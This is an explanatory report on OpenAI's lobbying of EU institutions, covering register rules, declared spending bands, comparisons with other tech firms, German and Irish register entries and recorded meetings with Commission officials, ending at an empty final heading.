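# OpenAI's EU lobbying: declared spending, lobbyists and meetings

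## How EU lobbying is recorded and how the watchdogs count it

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, lobbies the institutions of the European Union. Lobbying means trying to influence laws, policies or official decisions, and it is legal and routine in Brussels. The law that affects OpenAI most directly is the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Part of the company's lobbying is on public record: its declared spending, the number of people it assigns to the work, and the officials they have met. The company supplies the spending figure itself, and all the records have gaps.

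Three institutions make EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts proposals. The European Parliament, whose members (MEPs) are directly elected, and the Council, made up of national ministers, amend the draft and must agree on one text. A company that wants to influence a law can therefore lobby many people: the Commissioner in charge, the Commissioner's personal advisers (the cabinet), the civil servants who write the draft, the MEPs who steer it through committee, and the member states' diplomats. Companies send their own staff, hire consultancies and law firms, and pay into trade associations that lobby for a whole industry. Charities, trade unions and campaign groups lobby too. The EU's lobby register held 17,269 organisations on 27 April 2026, according to *Who really has the EU's ear* (Kergueno, 2026), an analysis for the anti-corruption group Transparency International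 EU. Companies and business associations made up 47 per cent of them and non-governmental organisations 27 per cent.

### The Transparency Register

The EU Transparency Register is a public database in which lobbying organisations describe themselves. The Commission and Parliament set it up in 2011, and the Council joined through the *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021*, which still governs the register. The register defines lobbying broadly, including commissioned studies and open letters as well as meetings, if the aim is to influence EU policy. It excludes some contacts, including chance encounters, legal advice on complying with existing law, and answers to a direct and specific request from an institution for facts, data or expertise. The last exemption could matter for an AI company, since officials drafting technical rules have good reason to ask developers how their systems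 work.

No law obliges lobbyists to register, but each institution restricts the access of those who do not. The register can therefore be called "mandatory", as in the agreement's full title, or voluntary, as in the *Guidelines* from the Secretariat of the Transparency Register. According to *Transparency in European Public Affairs*, a presentation by officials of the three institutions (Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel, 2025), an unregistered lobbyist cannot meet a Commissioner, a cabinet member or a Commission manager. Unregistered lobbyists also cannot get an access pass to Parliament, speak at its public hearings or meet the managers of its administration. The Council allows only registered lobbyists to meet its secretary-general and directors-general. MEPs may still meet anyone, though the rules recommend that they meet only registered organisations.

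A company that registers must state the yearly cost of its EU lobbying, its declared budget. It picks one of 33 bands, from "under €10,000" to "€10 million or more", rather than giving an exact sum. The bands are €100,000 wide between €100,000 and €1 million, and €1 million wide from €7 million upwards. For each person who lobbies, the company also states a share of working time (10, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent). The register converts these shares into full-time equivalents, so two people at half time count as one. The company names every consultancy or law firm it hires, with a cost band for each, and lists the associations it belongs to and the EU laws it is trying to influence. The register automatically adds the names of people with Parliament passes and a list of meetings with senior Commission figures.

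The Secretariat asks companies to include salaries, office costs, campaigns and events, travel, consultants' fees and the lobbying share of association fees in the budget. It gives the example of a firm with 25 employees and €100,000 in office costs. If five of them lobby full time, the firm should include €20,000 of those costs. If an association spends 60 per cent of its time on lobbying, a member should declare 60 per cent of its membership fee. The rules allow the same spending to appear twice, as a company's cost and as a consultancy's revenue. Organisations that represent no commercial interest declare their entire budget instead, so a charity's figure is not comparable with a company's.

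Every registrant must update its entry at least once every twelve months and report its costs for the most recent financial year with closed accounts. For example, a company whose financial year ends in December and which updates every November would report its 2024 lobbying costs in November 2025, and its entry would still show them in October 2026. The staff figure should be current at the time of the update. A newly founded organisation with no closed financial year may leave out the budget for up to 24 months.

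### Which meetings officials must publish

The Commission has published its leaders' meetings with lobbyists since 2014. For the first ten years, the duty to publish covered Commissioners, their cabinets and the directors-general, who head the Commission's departments. The Good Lobby, a group that campaigns for wider access to lobbying, puts their number at around 400. Their meetings with lobbyists are usually called high-level meetings.

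Since 1 January 2025, the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* (2024) has required everyone in a management post, down to heads of unit, to publish their meetings with lobbyists and to meet only registered ones. This brought the number of people covered to around 1,500, according to Soler's *Big tech, banking, energy* (2025) for Euronews. Within two weeks of a meeting, they must put online its date, place and subject, the names of the official and the organisation, and minutes with the main points raised. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081* (2024) sets the same rules for Commissioners and their cabinets. Under both decisions, the Commission withholds the names of the individual lobbyists.

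Meeting totals can't be fairly compared with those from earlier years because nearly four times as many people now report their meetings. A company's total could multiply even if it held no extra meetings. Kergueno counted 27,523 Commission meetings between December 2024 and 27 April 2026, more than in the whole of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's first five-year term, and attributes this largely to the new rules. Corporate access did grow, but the overall total doesn't measure by how much. A fair comparison has to be limited to ranks that had to report throughout. The news service Table.Media made one for cabinets and found that they met companies more often in 2025 than in any year since 2014, as quoted in LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026).

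Parliament's figures have a similar break. Its old rule required only committee chairs and MEPs with a leading role on a file, such as the rapporteur who drafts Parliament's position, to disclose meetings. After the Qatargate scandal of December 2022, over alleged Qatari influence on MEPs, Parliament extended the duty to all members and their assistants. In the first year of the Parliament elected in 2024, they disclosed more than 30,000 meetings, 314 per cent more than in the same period of the previous Parliament, according to The Good Lobby (2025). These logs are also harder to search because MEPs type in the organisation's name themselves. Kergueno found that only slightly over half of them use the name in the register, so a search for one company can easily miss some of its meetings.

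The Council is the largest gap in the records. National governments negotiate there through their permanent representations, which are in effect embassies to the EU, and the agreement does not cover them. In a 2024 audit of the register, the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, found that member states had made only a political promise. Under it, each country's ambassador and deputy ambassador would meet only registered lobbyists, and publish those meetings, while their country held the Council's rotating presidency and during the six months before. Most contact between companies and national governments therefore does not appear in EU records.

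### Who does the counting

Most published totals of corporate lobbying in Brussels come from two campaign groups, the Brussels-based Corporate Europe Observatory (the Observatory) and the German group LobbyControl. Together they run LobbyFacts, a database that has copied the register since 2012 and adds the Commission's lists of meetings. Its main use is for looking up companies' past declarations, because it keeps old entries in searchable form, while the register's own website shows the current one. LobbyFacts also copies the mistakes in its sources. Since January 2025, its meeting data have included the newly covered managers.

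Neither group is neutral or claims to be. Both want meetings with lower-ranking officials published too, and both want "firewalls" against Big Tech, modelled on the existing restrictions on contact with the tobacco industry. They argue for these aims in their reports, and their choice of examples reflects that. But anyone can check their numbers against the official entries.

Because companies declare a spending band rather than an exact figure, the groups count each band at its lower end, so €100,000 to €199,999 becomes €100,000. This cautious method makes their totals too low if companies declare honestly. The undercount is proportionally largest for small budgets. A company in that band may have spent almost twice the sum counted, while one in the band that starts at €7 million can have spent at most a seventh more than the sum counted. The method also distorts changes over time. A company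 whose spending rises from €199,000 to €201,000 appears to have doubled it. Because the top band has no ceiling, growth beyond €10 million is not counted unless the company volunteers a figure.

The groups' best-known product is a yearly ranking. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *The EU's lobby league table* (2025) uses a €1 million threshold to single out the biggest spenders. Soler's Euronews article on the ranking wrongly stated that only organisations spending over €1 million have to disclose their lobbying budgets. The register's lowest spending band is below €10,000, and the Secretariat expects even an organisation with one person lobbying for a tenth of their time to register. A company that declares less than €1 million is therefore left out of the ranking but still appears in the register.

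### Wrong entries

In September 2022 the two groups reported hundreds of implausible entries in the register to the Secretariat, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Complaint to EU lobby transparency register* (2022). The Court of Auditors, which is not a campaign group, also found duplicate registrations and inconsistent or incomplete financial data, though it noted that checks had recently improved.

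In a further complaint in 2025, the groups challenged 28 entries. Seventeen organisations corrected theirs, the Secretariat removed seven, and four confirmed their data, according to The Brussels Times' *Major companies found to be misreporting EU lobbying spending*. The groups value the changes at €47.745 million: €2.45 million added, €23.145 million cut and €22.15 million in entries that left the register. Nearly 95 per cent of that total was spending removed from the register. One of the removed organisations was Charleroi Entreprendre, a business-support body in southern Belgium with a declared budget of up to €2 million, no Parliament passes and no recorded meetings. Such bodies may have entered their whole budget by mistake.

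Understated budgets involved less money but better-known companies. Nestlé added €850,000 and the fertiliser maker Yara €600,000, together more than half of all the additions. *Amazon's EU lobbying spend hits €5M* (Kroet, 2024) reported that a year earlier Amazon had raised its figure for 2023 from €2.75 million to €5 million after a complaint by several organisations. These cases can't be used to estimate the register's error rate, because the groups picked the entries that looked worst. They do suggest that when a large company with a real Brussels operation gets its budget wrong, it is more likely to have understated it than overstated it.

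For their 2026 ranking, based on data from 11 May 2026, the groups found 189 organisations declaring €1 million or more and excluded 16 whose figures they judged implausibly high. None of the 16 had a Brussels office or a Parliament pass, and most had few or no high-level meetings. The groups published the list of excluded organisations.

The same method works in the other direction, and LobbyControl applied it to the food company Danone. In February 2026 Danone's declared budget dropped from €400,000–€499,999 to €50,000–€99,999. Yet its entry lists a Brussels office, at least 2.5 full-time equivalents, many association memberships and a consultancy, Acumen Public Affairs, at €50,000–€99,999 for 2025. Under the Secretariat's rules, the budget must cover the lobbying share of all of these. Even if the total was €99,999 and Acumen received only €50,000, about €20,000 would remain for each full-time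 lobbyist before any rent or membership fees, which is not a professional salary in Brussels. Under the old budget, even a total of €400,000 with €99,999 going to Acumen would leave about €120,000 each, which is consistent with the rest of the entry.

The calculation cannot show which field is wrong. Acumen's entry does not list Danone as a client for that period, so the consultancy line may be the mistake, but even without it the ceiling would be only €40,000 per lobbyist. Hiring the team after the end of the financial year would also produce a mismatch, but Danone's earlier budget makes that unlikely. The test would also miss a company that understated its staff and spending by the same proportion.

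The Secretariat, which had the equivalent of ten full-time staff in 2022, examined 3,536 new applications and 4,441 existing registrations in 2024. Navarro and colleagues reported that by mid-November 2025 it had made over 6,000 checks on new applications but only about 1,800 on existing entries. The likely reason is the Commission's new meeting rule, which led thousands of organisations to register for the first time and left the Secretariat less time to check existing entries.

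When the Secretariat finds a false entry, it can demand a correction, suspend or remove the registrant and, in serious cases, bar it from returning for up to two years. It cannot impose a fine, because the agreement binds the institutions and is not a law. The Court of Auditors points out that Germany can fine lobbyists up to €50,000 for deliberately breaking the rules of its national register. The auditors also found that only six removals between 2019 and 2022 followed a complaint and an investigation. Removal has been a heavier sanction since 2025, because a removed lobbyist now loses access to every Commission manager. But a company that corrects its figures promptly stays on the register, and Nestlé and Yara received no penalty.

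This is why the Observatory and LobbyControl call for a legally binding register with real sanctions for inaccurate data. The institutions had committed to reviewing the 2021 agreement by 2 July 2025. In November 2025 the Transparency Register website had minutes from a working group on revision and a list of measures to consider "in the event of a review". In June 2026 the two groups still called the register voluntary and said a binding one was long overdue.

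## What OpenAI declares, beside Google, Microsoft and Meta

OpenAI's declared EU budget is missing from the main published comparisons of tech companies. LobbyControl's 2026 report on the biggest spenders gives no figure for it. LobbyControl and the Observatory also published a study of the whole tech sector in October 2025. *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025), in Euronews, lists the study's largest budgets, and OpenAI's is not among them. *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (Marinescu, 2025), a fuller account in the Romanian newspaper Bursa, mentions OpenAI as a recent arrival in the register but gives no budget for it.

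These sources also leave out OpenAI's registration date, lobbying staff, Parliament passes, consultancies and memberships. OpenAI's entry in the register should list them all.

The text of the 2026 report discusses only some of the 173 organisations above the €1 million threshold, and the full list is in a separate data sheet. OpenAI does not appear in the text but may still be above the threshold. The text also omits Google's total, although Google must be above the threshold because its budget rose by €1 million in a year.

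The October 2025 study allows a rough upper limit on OpenAI's declared spending. Its ten biggest spenders were Meta, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, the chipmaker Qualcomm, Google, the trade association DigitalEurope, Telefónica, Intel and Samsung, which together declared €49 million. Meta declared €10 million, and Microsoft and Apple €7 million each. That leaves €25 million for the other seven, so the smallest of them declared about €3.6 million at most. OpenAI was not in the top ten, so any budget it declared at that time was no higher than that, counting from the lower end of its band. Meta therefore declared more than twice as much as OpenAI, and possibly many times as much.

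### The three larger companies

The table shows the lower end of each declared band. The figures for 2020 and 2023 are later budgets minus the increases the two groups reported. A dash means the sources give no figure.

| Date of the data | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May 2020 | – | – | €5 million | €4.25 million |
| August 2021 | – | €5.75 million | €5.25 million | €5.5 million |
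| 2023 | – | – | €5 million | €8 million |
| October 2025 | outside the top ten | in the top ten | €7 million | €10 million |
| 11 May 2026 | – | €1 million more than a year earlier | €7 million | €10 million or more |
| Parliament passes, October 2025 | – | 16 | 11 | – |

The dates are when the two groups read or published the data, not when the companies spent the money. Kroet and Marinescu give no staff numbers for individual companies.

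In 2021 the three companies' declared lobbying budgets were within 10 per cent of one another. *The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy and colleagues, 2021), the first of the two groups' studies of the tech sector, ranked Google first. Meta, then still called Facebook, has since taken a clear lead. By May 2026 its declared budget was 135 per cent above its May 2020 level, while Microsoft's was 40 per cent above.

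Microsoft's spending band in May 2026 ran from €7 million to €7,999,999, and Meta was in the top band, which starts at €10 million. These bands imply that Meta spent at least 1.25 times as much as Microsoft, or at least 1.43 times as much if Microsoft was at the bottom of its band. The ratio has no upper limit because Meta's band has no ceiling.

Microsoft's declared budget was in the same band in October 2025 and May 2026, so the actual amount could have risen or fallen by almost €1 million.

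Google's total is harder to pin down. Amazon's budget rose by €2 million to €9 million in the year to May 2026, so it was €7 million in May 2025. If it was unchanged in October, the top four companies accounted for €31 million of the €49 million, and the other six organisations, including Google, averaged €3 million. Google could have matched Microsoft only if the other five averaged €2.2 million. That is possible, but Kroet's list seems to be in order of size and puts Google behind Qualcomm, which declared only €4.5 million in May 2026. Google had probably fallen well behind Microsoft by late 2025, and may even have declared less than in 2021. The rise of €1 million by May 2026 would have closed part of the gap.

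Google nevertheless had 16 Parliament passes and Microsoft had 11. DigitalEurope had 27, and GSMA Europe, which represents mobile operators, had 10. If these are the four highest numbers in the study, Meta had at most ten passes, despite having the largest budget of any company. The number of passes is therefore a poor measure of spending. It reflects how many people a company wants to be able to send into Parliament's buildings, and a company can spend heavily on consultants, studies or advertising without needing more passes.

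According to Marinescu, the largest tech companies together spend over €9 million of their lobbying money a year on outside consultancies, lobby groups, think tanks and similar bodies. Amazon spends €2.84 million, Apple €2.3 million and Meta €1.5 million, which leaves a little over €2 million for the other companies.

Even an exact figure for OpenAI would not show how its spending on the AI Act compares with that of Google, Microsoft and Meta. Those three also lobby on competition law, online content, data protection, advertising and cloud services, and the register does not break down budgets by law. OpenAI has a narrower business, so a larger share of its lobbying presumably concerns AI. Meta's total could be several times OpenAI's without Meta spending several times as much on the AI Act.

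### The sector's totals

The October 2025 study put the tech sector's declared lobbying spending at €151 million a year, up from €113 million in the 2023 study and €97 million in the 2021 study. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation is at an all-time* (2025) gives the growth as 33.6 per cent over two years and 55.6 per cent over four.

Meta's €10 million made up 6.6 per cent of the 2025 total and Microsoft's €7 million 4.6 per cent. The ten biggest spenders together accounted for about a third. Their combined budget had grown by 22.5 per cent in two years, from €40 million to €49 million, while spending by the rest of the sector grew by about 40 per cent. Most of the increase came from outside the top ten.

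Part of the increase came from new registrants. According to Marinescu's account of the study, the number of tech companies and associations in the register rose from 565 in 2023 to 733 in 2025. On those numbers, the average budget barely changed, from €200,000 to €206,000, and new registrants explain nearly all the growth. But Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023) gave the 2023 count as 651. With that figure, the average budget rose by 19 per cent, and new registrants explain less than half of the growth. The two groups may have changed their definition of the sector between the studies. Because the two counts for 2023 differ, it is unclear how much of the increase came from higher budgets.

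The study gives two reasons for the larger number of registrants, including the arrival of AI developers. It names OpenAI, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, Mistral AI from France and Aleph Alpha from Germany. These four can explain only a small part of the net increase of 168 organisations. Marinescu does not say how much money they added.

The other reason is the Commission's new rules on meetings, which probably mattered much more. Kergueno found that 4,112 organisations of all kinds joined the register in 2025, compared with hundreds in most years of the previous decade. If a company had lobbied for years without registering and signed up in 2025 to keep its access, its whole budget was added to the sector total, even if it spent no more than before. The rise from €113 million to €151 million therefore overstates the growth in actual lobbying. The increases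 at Meta and Microsoft are not affected, since both were in the register throughout.

The €151 million total also counts some money twice, because companies and their associations both declare the lobbying that membership fees pay for. DigitalEurope and its members, for example, are all included. Double counting raises the total, while counting each band at its lower end reduces it, and nobody has worked out which effect is larger.

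Staff numbers are a partial check on the spending figures. The number of lobbyists in the sector rose from 699 to 890 full-time equivalents between the two studies, as The Brussels Times also reported. That 27 per cent increase is not far below the increase in spending. Spending per full-time lobbyist rose from about €162,000 to €170,000, which is plausible for salaries, offices and outside help in Brussels. However, the staff figures come from the same entries as the budgets, and new registrants raise both. The study also counted 437 people with Parliament passes, but some of them lobby part time, so that figure is not directly comparable with the 890 full-time equivalents.

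LobbyControl's 2026 report gives a figure for tech of €73 million, much lower than the €151 million because it covers only the 23 tech companies and associations that declare €1 million or more and leaves out hundreds of smaller registrants. The previous year's edition is a better comparison because it used the same threshold, with data from 8 February 2025, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2025). Proto Thema, a Greek newspaper, reported that edition's figure for tech as €67 million. On that basis, spending by the largest tech lobbyists rose by about 9 per cent in 15 months.

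Tech spending was 57.8 per cent, or €26.74 million, higher than in 2020, the largest absolute increase of any sector. It also exceeded spending by finance (€66.75 million) and energy (€52 million). The number of tech organisations above the threshold did not grow between 2020 and 2026, so tech's increase came from bigger budgets. The 23 organisations would make up only about 3 per cent of the registrants in the October 2025 study but nearly half of the spending, although the two datasets are seven months apart. If OpenAI declares less than €1 million, its spending is included in the broader total but not in the €73 million.

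### OpenAI in the German register

Germany keeps its own register, the Lobbyregister, for lobbying of the federal government and the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. OpenAI's entries there give yearly sums in bands €10,000 wide. The EU bands between €100,000 and €1 million are ten times as wide, so the German figures are more precise.

Lobbyregister's *Sandro Gianella* (2024) shows that the first entry, dated 12 April 2024, was in an individual's name, with OpenAI written underneath. It listed spending of €1 to €10,000 for 2023. OpenAI Ireland Ltd, a Dublin company, later became the registrant under the same number. It declared €10,001 to €20,000 and 0.20 full-time equivalents for 2024, according to Lobbyregister's *OpenAI Ireland Ltd* (2025). The version of 5 August 2026, Lobbyregister's *OpenAI Ireland Ltd* (2026), lists €180,001 to €190,000 for 2025, 0.25 full-time equivalents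 and six named lobbyists.

From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's declared German spending grew between ninefold and nineteenfold, while its declared staff time grew by only a quarter. Salaries alone could explain the 2024 budget, which came to between €50,000 and €100,000 per full-time equivalent. The 2025 budget came to at least €720,000 per full-time equivalent, so most of the new money must have gone on something other than salaries, unless one of the figures is wrong.

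Consultants are one possible explanation. On 2 October 2024 the consultancy GC Germany GmbH registered a project for OpenAI Ireland on the AI Act's implementation in German law. In Lobbyregister's *Umsetzung des EU AI Acts (2024/1689) in nationale Gesetzgebung* (2025), GC Germany states that it advises the client on political developments and how to approach politicians and officials. It also contacts members of the Bundestag, their staff and ministry staff on the client's behalf. If the work began around the time of registration, 2025 was the first full year of fees. Testing this explanation would require knowing how large the fees were and whether OpenAI included them in its total.

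OpenAI describes its aim in almost the same words as its consultancy does. Lobbyregister's *Wettbewerbsfähige Umsetzung des EU AI Acts in Deutschland* (2026) lists the aim as establishing "innovative and competitive" AI regulation in Germany and Europe. The AI Act applies directly in every member state, but national governments choose the authorities that enforce it, so companies have a reason to lobby in national capitals as well as Brussels.

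The same is true of Ireland, where OpenAI has its European company. The Currency (2025), an Irish business news site, obtained documents showing that OpenAI representatives spoke to officials of the Department of Enterprise in September and October 2024 about how Ireland would enforce the new rules. It names Martin Signoux, OpenAI's policy lead for Europe, and Julie Lavet, who also worked on EU policy. Lobbying.ie's *OpenAI Ireland Ltd* (2024) lists Lavet as the responsible person in the Irish lobby register, which OpenAI Ireland joined on 4 November 2024. The entry contains no spending figure.

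These records suggest that OpenAI's European policy team has grown, from one name in the German register in April 2024 to six in August 2026. Together, the six account for only 0.25 full-time equivalents. If they shared that time equally, each spent about 4 per cent of their working time on German lobbying, or roughly nine days a year. They may well spend the rest on other countries or on Brussels. In the EU register, the same six people would count as at least 0.6 full-time equivalents, because the smallest share of working time that can be declared there is 10 per cent.

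The German sums should not be added to an EU budget, because the two registers cover different institutions and have their own rules on what to count. A lobbyist or consultant who works on the AI Act in both Berlin and Brussels could also appear in both registers. The German figure can't replace the missing EU one either, since a company may spend far more in one city than in the other. OpenAI spends much more on lobbying the US federal government than on lobbying in Germany. It spent $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and $1.2 million in the second, according to Quartz (2026).

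## OpenAI's recorded meetings with the Commission and Parliament

Public records show more about whom OpenAI has met in Brussels than about what it spends there. Officials and MEPs disclose many of their meetings, and journalists and campaigners have obtained the Commission's notes on several. No published count covers all of OpenAI's meetings. The Observatory's work on 2023, when the EU institutions were negotiating the final text of the AI Act, comes closest.

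### The 2023 counts

Corporate Europe Observatory published two studies of lobbying on the AI Act that year. *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, from February, describes how American tech companies tried to influence the draft law through direct pressure, covert groups and experts they funded. *Byte by byte*, from November, includes figures for OpenAI.

For Parliament, the Observatory used a copy of MEPs' published meetings that the tracking project Parltrack made on 12 October 2023. The copy held 51,846 meetings, 12,924 of them from 2023. The Observatory counted a meeting as about AI if its "title" or "related" field contained "AI", "artificial intelligence" or a similar phrase in any language. It then sorted the lobbyists by type, such as industry, trade association or civil society, and left the type blank if it found no public information.

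There were 277 recorded meetings on AI in 2023. Companies and trade associations accounted for 185 of them, or 67 per cent, up from 56 per cent in 2019–2022. Civil society accounted for about 10 per cent, down from 13 per cent.

OpenAI had seven meetings, 2.5 per cent of the total. Four took place in March, when the MEPs leading on the law proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Google and Microsoft also had four each that month, and the American Chamber of Commerce, which represents US companies, had seven. Over the whole year, according to the Observatory, Google, Microsoft and the Chamber had far more meetings than anyone else, including OpenAI.

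All these numbers are minimums, because most MEPs did not yet have to disclose their meetings and the search would have missed a meeting titled "digital policy". The data also stop two months before the negotiators reached a deal. The industry share is probably more reliable than the totals, unless MEPs logged meetings with companies more carefully than meetings with charities.

Of the 277 meetings MEPs logged, 225 took place before they voted on their position in June. Meetings with the Commission peaked in June and July, as the trilogue began. Over the year, the Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI with senior Commission officials: 84 with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics.

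OpenAI had at least two meetings with Commissioners or their cabinets, one with the Commission's president and one with a cabinet. The study doesn't give totals for OpenAI, Microsoft or Meta, but Google had the most, with ten.

Corporate Europe Observatory's December 2023 statement, *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*, attributed industry's 86 per cent share of these meetings to visits by the chief executives of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, but a few visits can't explain 84 meetings. Civil society's 12 per cent share was also not far below what is normal at the Commission. In Kergueno's data for December 2024 to April 2026, 16 per cent of Commission meetings on all subjects involved NGOs, though those figures include meetings with lower-ranking officials.

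### High-level meetings since 2023

The table lists the high-level meetings that appear in released documents, minutes and news reports. OpenAI may have had other meetings, including during the gaps between the listed dates.

| Date | Commission side | Known subject |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2023 | Roberto Viola, director-general for digital policy | ChatGPT's safety features |
| 31 May 2023 | Members of Commissioner Margrethe Vestager's cabinet | AI |
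| 1 June 2023 | President Ursula von der Leyen | AI's benefits and risks |
| June 2023 (planned) | Commissioner Thierry Breton | AI Act and a voluntary AI pact |
| 12 January 2024 | Vestager | – |
| 21 March 2024 | Olivier Guersent, director-general for competition | – |
| 24 September 2025 | Office of Commissioner Teresa Ribera | Competition policy and the Digital Markets Act |

OpenAI's contacts with the Commission began before ChatGPT existed. Records obtained by Margarida da Silva (*Exchanges with OpenAI*) show meetings with the digital department on 13 April and 16 June 2022. Three OpenAI employees attended the June meeting, according to Perrigo's investigation for Time, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). Perrigo calls it their first meeting with Commission officials in Brussels, so the April one may have taken place online or elsewhere. By March 2023, four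 months after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI was meeting the head of the department.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, toured world capitals in May and June 2023. In London, he told reporters that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he soon withdrew the remark. He also reportedly cancelled a planned trip to Brussels (The Decoder, *AI overregulation*, 2023). On 30 May, a Commission spokesperson announced that Altman would meet von der Leyen that Thursday (Meijer, *EU’s von der Leyen to meet OpenAI CEO Altman on Thursday*, Reuters). Von der Leyen afterwards posted a photograph and wrote that "we must mitigate risks and build trust" (Goyal, *EU chief meets Open AI CEO, says 'We must mitigate AI risks'*, 2023).

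The day before, OpenAI had met members of Vestager's cabinet. The files Maximilian Henning obtained, *Documents related to 31.05.2023 meeting with OpenAI* (2023), include the minutes and a request from OpenAI to meet the Commissioner. The company had two high-level meetings in two days, about two weeks before Parliament voted on the AI Act.

Breton, the Commissioner for the internal market, planned to meet Altman in San Francisco later in June. Inquirer's *EU's Breton to discuss AI rules with OpenAI CEO in June* (2023), a Reuters report, lists the planned topics as how OpenAI would implement the AI Act and a voluntary "AI pact". The files da Silva requested on 4 May include an undated report of a meeting with OpenAI in San Francisco. The request came before Breton's planned trip, which suggests that the report describes an earlier visit.

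Vestager met OpenAI's leadership in San Francisco on 12 January 2024. Christina Gennet's request for documents, *Vestager and tech, AI* (2024), lists meetings with Apple and Google on the same day, and another Gennet request, *Meetings* (2024), adds the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI was therefore one of at least four companies on Vestager's schedule, so the meeting is weak evidence of special access. Vestager also met Mistral AI, a much smaller company, that April.

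Two months after the San Francisco trip, OpenAI's general counsel, its chief lawyer, asked to meet Guersent, the Commission's top competition official. In *Meeting with OpenAI 21 March 2024*, Da Silva (2025) requested the minutes and all correspondence. The Commission released emails about arranging the meeting but no minutes, so what was discussed is unknown. The general counsel's involvement suggests a legal matter.

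### The meeting with Ribera's office

The meeting of 24 September 2025 is better documented. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Tells EU Regulators They Should Facilitate Competition in AI Markets* quotes the Commission's minutes, in which OpenAI describes having difficulty competing with "entrenched companies" in markets "from cloud computing to app developments". OpenAI asked regulators to act in time to stop large platforms from locking in their customers, and said that "access to key data is essential". The Digital Markets Act, one of the meeting's listed subjects, restricts how the largest online platforms may treat rivals and business users.

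Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns EU Antitrust Watchdogs of Big Tech’s Data Dominance* (2025) identified the companies as Google, Microsoft and Apple. None of the three appears in the minutes. PYMNTS reported that the names came from an unnamed source who spoke to Bloomberg, and that OpenAI had not made a formal antitrust complaint. The names fit the markets OpenAI mentioned, since Google and Microsoft sell cloud services and Apple and Google run the main app stores. OpenAI declined to comment on the meeting but pointed Bloomberg to a blog post in which it had accused Google of dictating the terms of access to data.

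Microsoft's inclusion is surprising because it had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by 2023, though the two had since become competitors and were renegotiating their partnership at the time. If the source is right, OpenAI was asking the EU to restrain one of its main backers. Either way, OpenAI was asking for stricter enforcement of an EU law against other companies, so not all of its meetings can be counted as lobbying against regulation.

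The minutes were due online within two weeks, and Bloomberg reported on them on the fifteenth day. By contrast, da Silva's 2023 request for records of earlier meetings had taken more than six months. The digital department sent over a dozen identical apologies for the delay, and da Silva had to appeal before receiving the files.

### Contacts in 2026

OpenAI's known contacts in 2026 were partly about supervision of its products. On 11 May a Commission spokesperson said OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new AI model (Landauro, 2026, *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models*, Reuters). The spokesperson said the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without reaching an agreement on access, but did not say how many times it had met OpenAI.

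Whether such talks are lobbying is debatable. The register exempts answers to officials' requests, but OpenAI made this offer on its own initiative. A company can also use a discussion about testing a model to argue about how strict the tests should be, and a count of meetings doesn't show whether that happened.

A week later, on 18 May, OpenAI gave a workshop for the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The agenda (EDPS, 2026) lists an overview of OpenAI's privacy programme and a technical session on Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal data in text. All EDPS staff were invited, including senior management. The workshop was the fourth in a series with large tech companies, and *Institutional agenda* lists a similar one with Meta. Because the EDPS is independent of the Commission, the workshop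 would not appear in a count of Commission meetings.

In April, two OpenAI employees met staff of online-safety organisations from 11 countries, according to the attendance list in Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with OpenAI* (2026). Better Internet for Kids is an EU-backed child-safety programme. Most attendees were not EU officials, so the usual meeting counts also exclude this one, although such organisations may later advise governments on rules for children's use of chatbots.

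### Comparison with the largest companies

For their October 2025 study, the Observatory and LobbyControl again counted meetings and found that "Big Tech" had 146 with the Commission and 232 with MEPs in the first half of that year. AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025* and Marinescu give the same figures for individual companies.

| January–June 2025 | Commission | MEPs |
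|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 43 | 49 |
| Microsoft | 36 | 34 |
| Google | 35 | 47 |
| Apple | 29 | 47 |
| Meta | 27 | 63 |
| Sum of the five | 170 | 240 |
| Total in the study | 146 | 232 |

The study almost certainly did not include OpenAI. The five companies' figures already add up to more than the totals, presumably because some meetings involved more than one of them, and Marinescu's account refers to "all five Big Tech giants". The study therefore can't be used to estimate how often OpenAI met officials in 2025.

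The study found an average of three meetings per working day with the Commission and Parliament combined, including 1.17 with the Commission. Press reports of the study give different figures because Kroet quotes the groups on the Commission meetings only ("more than one" a day), while MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) quotes the combined average.

AI came up in 58 of the 146 Commission meetings, more than any other subject, so the five companies discussed it with the Commission almost ten times a month. OpenAI had six confirmed high-level meetings in two and a half years. Comparing these figures exaggerates the difference, because the 2025 count includes meetings with lower-ranking managers, and OpenAI's list contains only high-level meetings that a journalist or campaigner reported or asked about.

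AppleInsider's article also reproduces the study's chart of the ten biggest spenders, which lists Google at €4.5 million and the smallest budget at €2 million. This lowers the upper limit on OpenAI's declared budget in October 2025 from about €3.6 million to €2 million.

A later count for Parliament gives a looser upper limit on OpenAI's meetings. In *5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels*, Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario (2026) used data from the company MEP Analytics and found 699 meetings between American tech and IT companies and MEPs since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had 458 of them. All the other American tech companies, presumably including OpenAI, had the remaining 241 over about 16 months.

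### What a count leaves out

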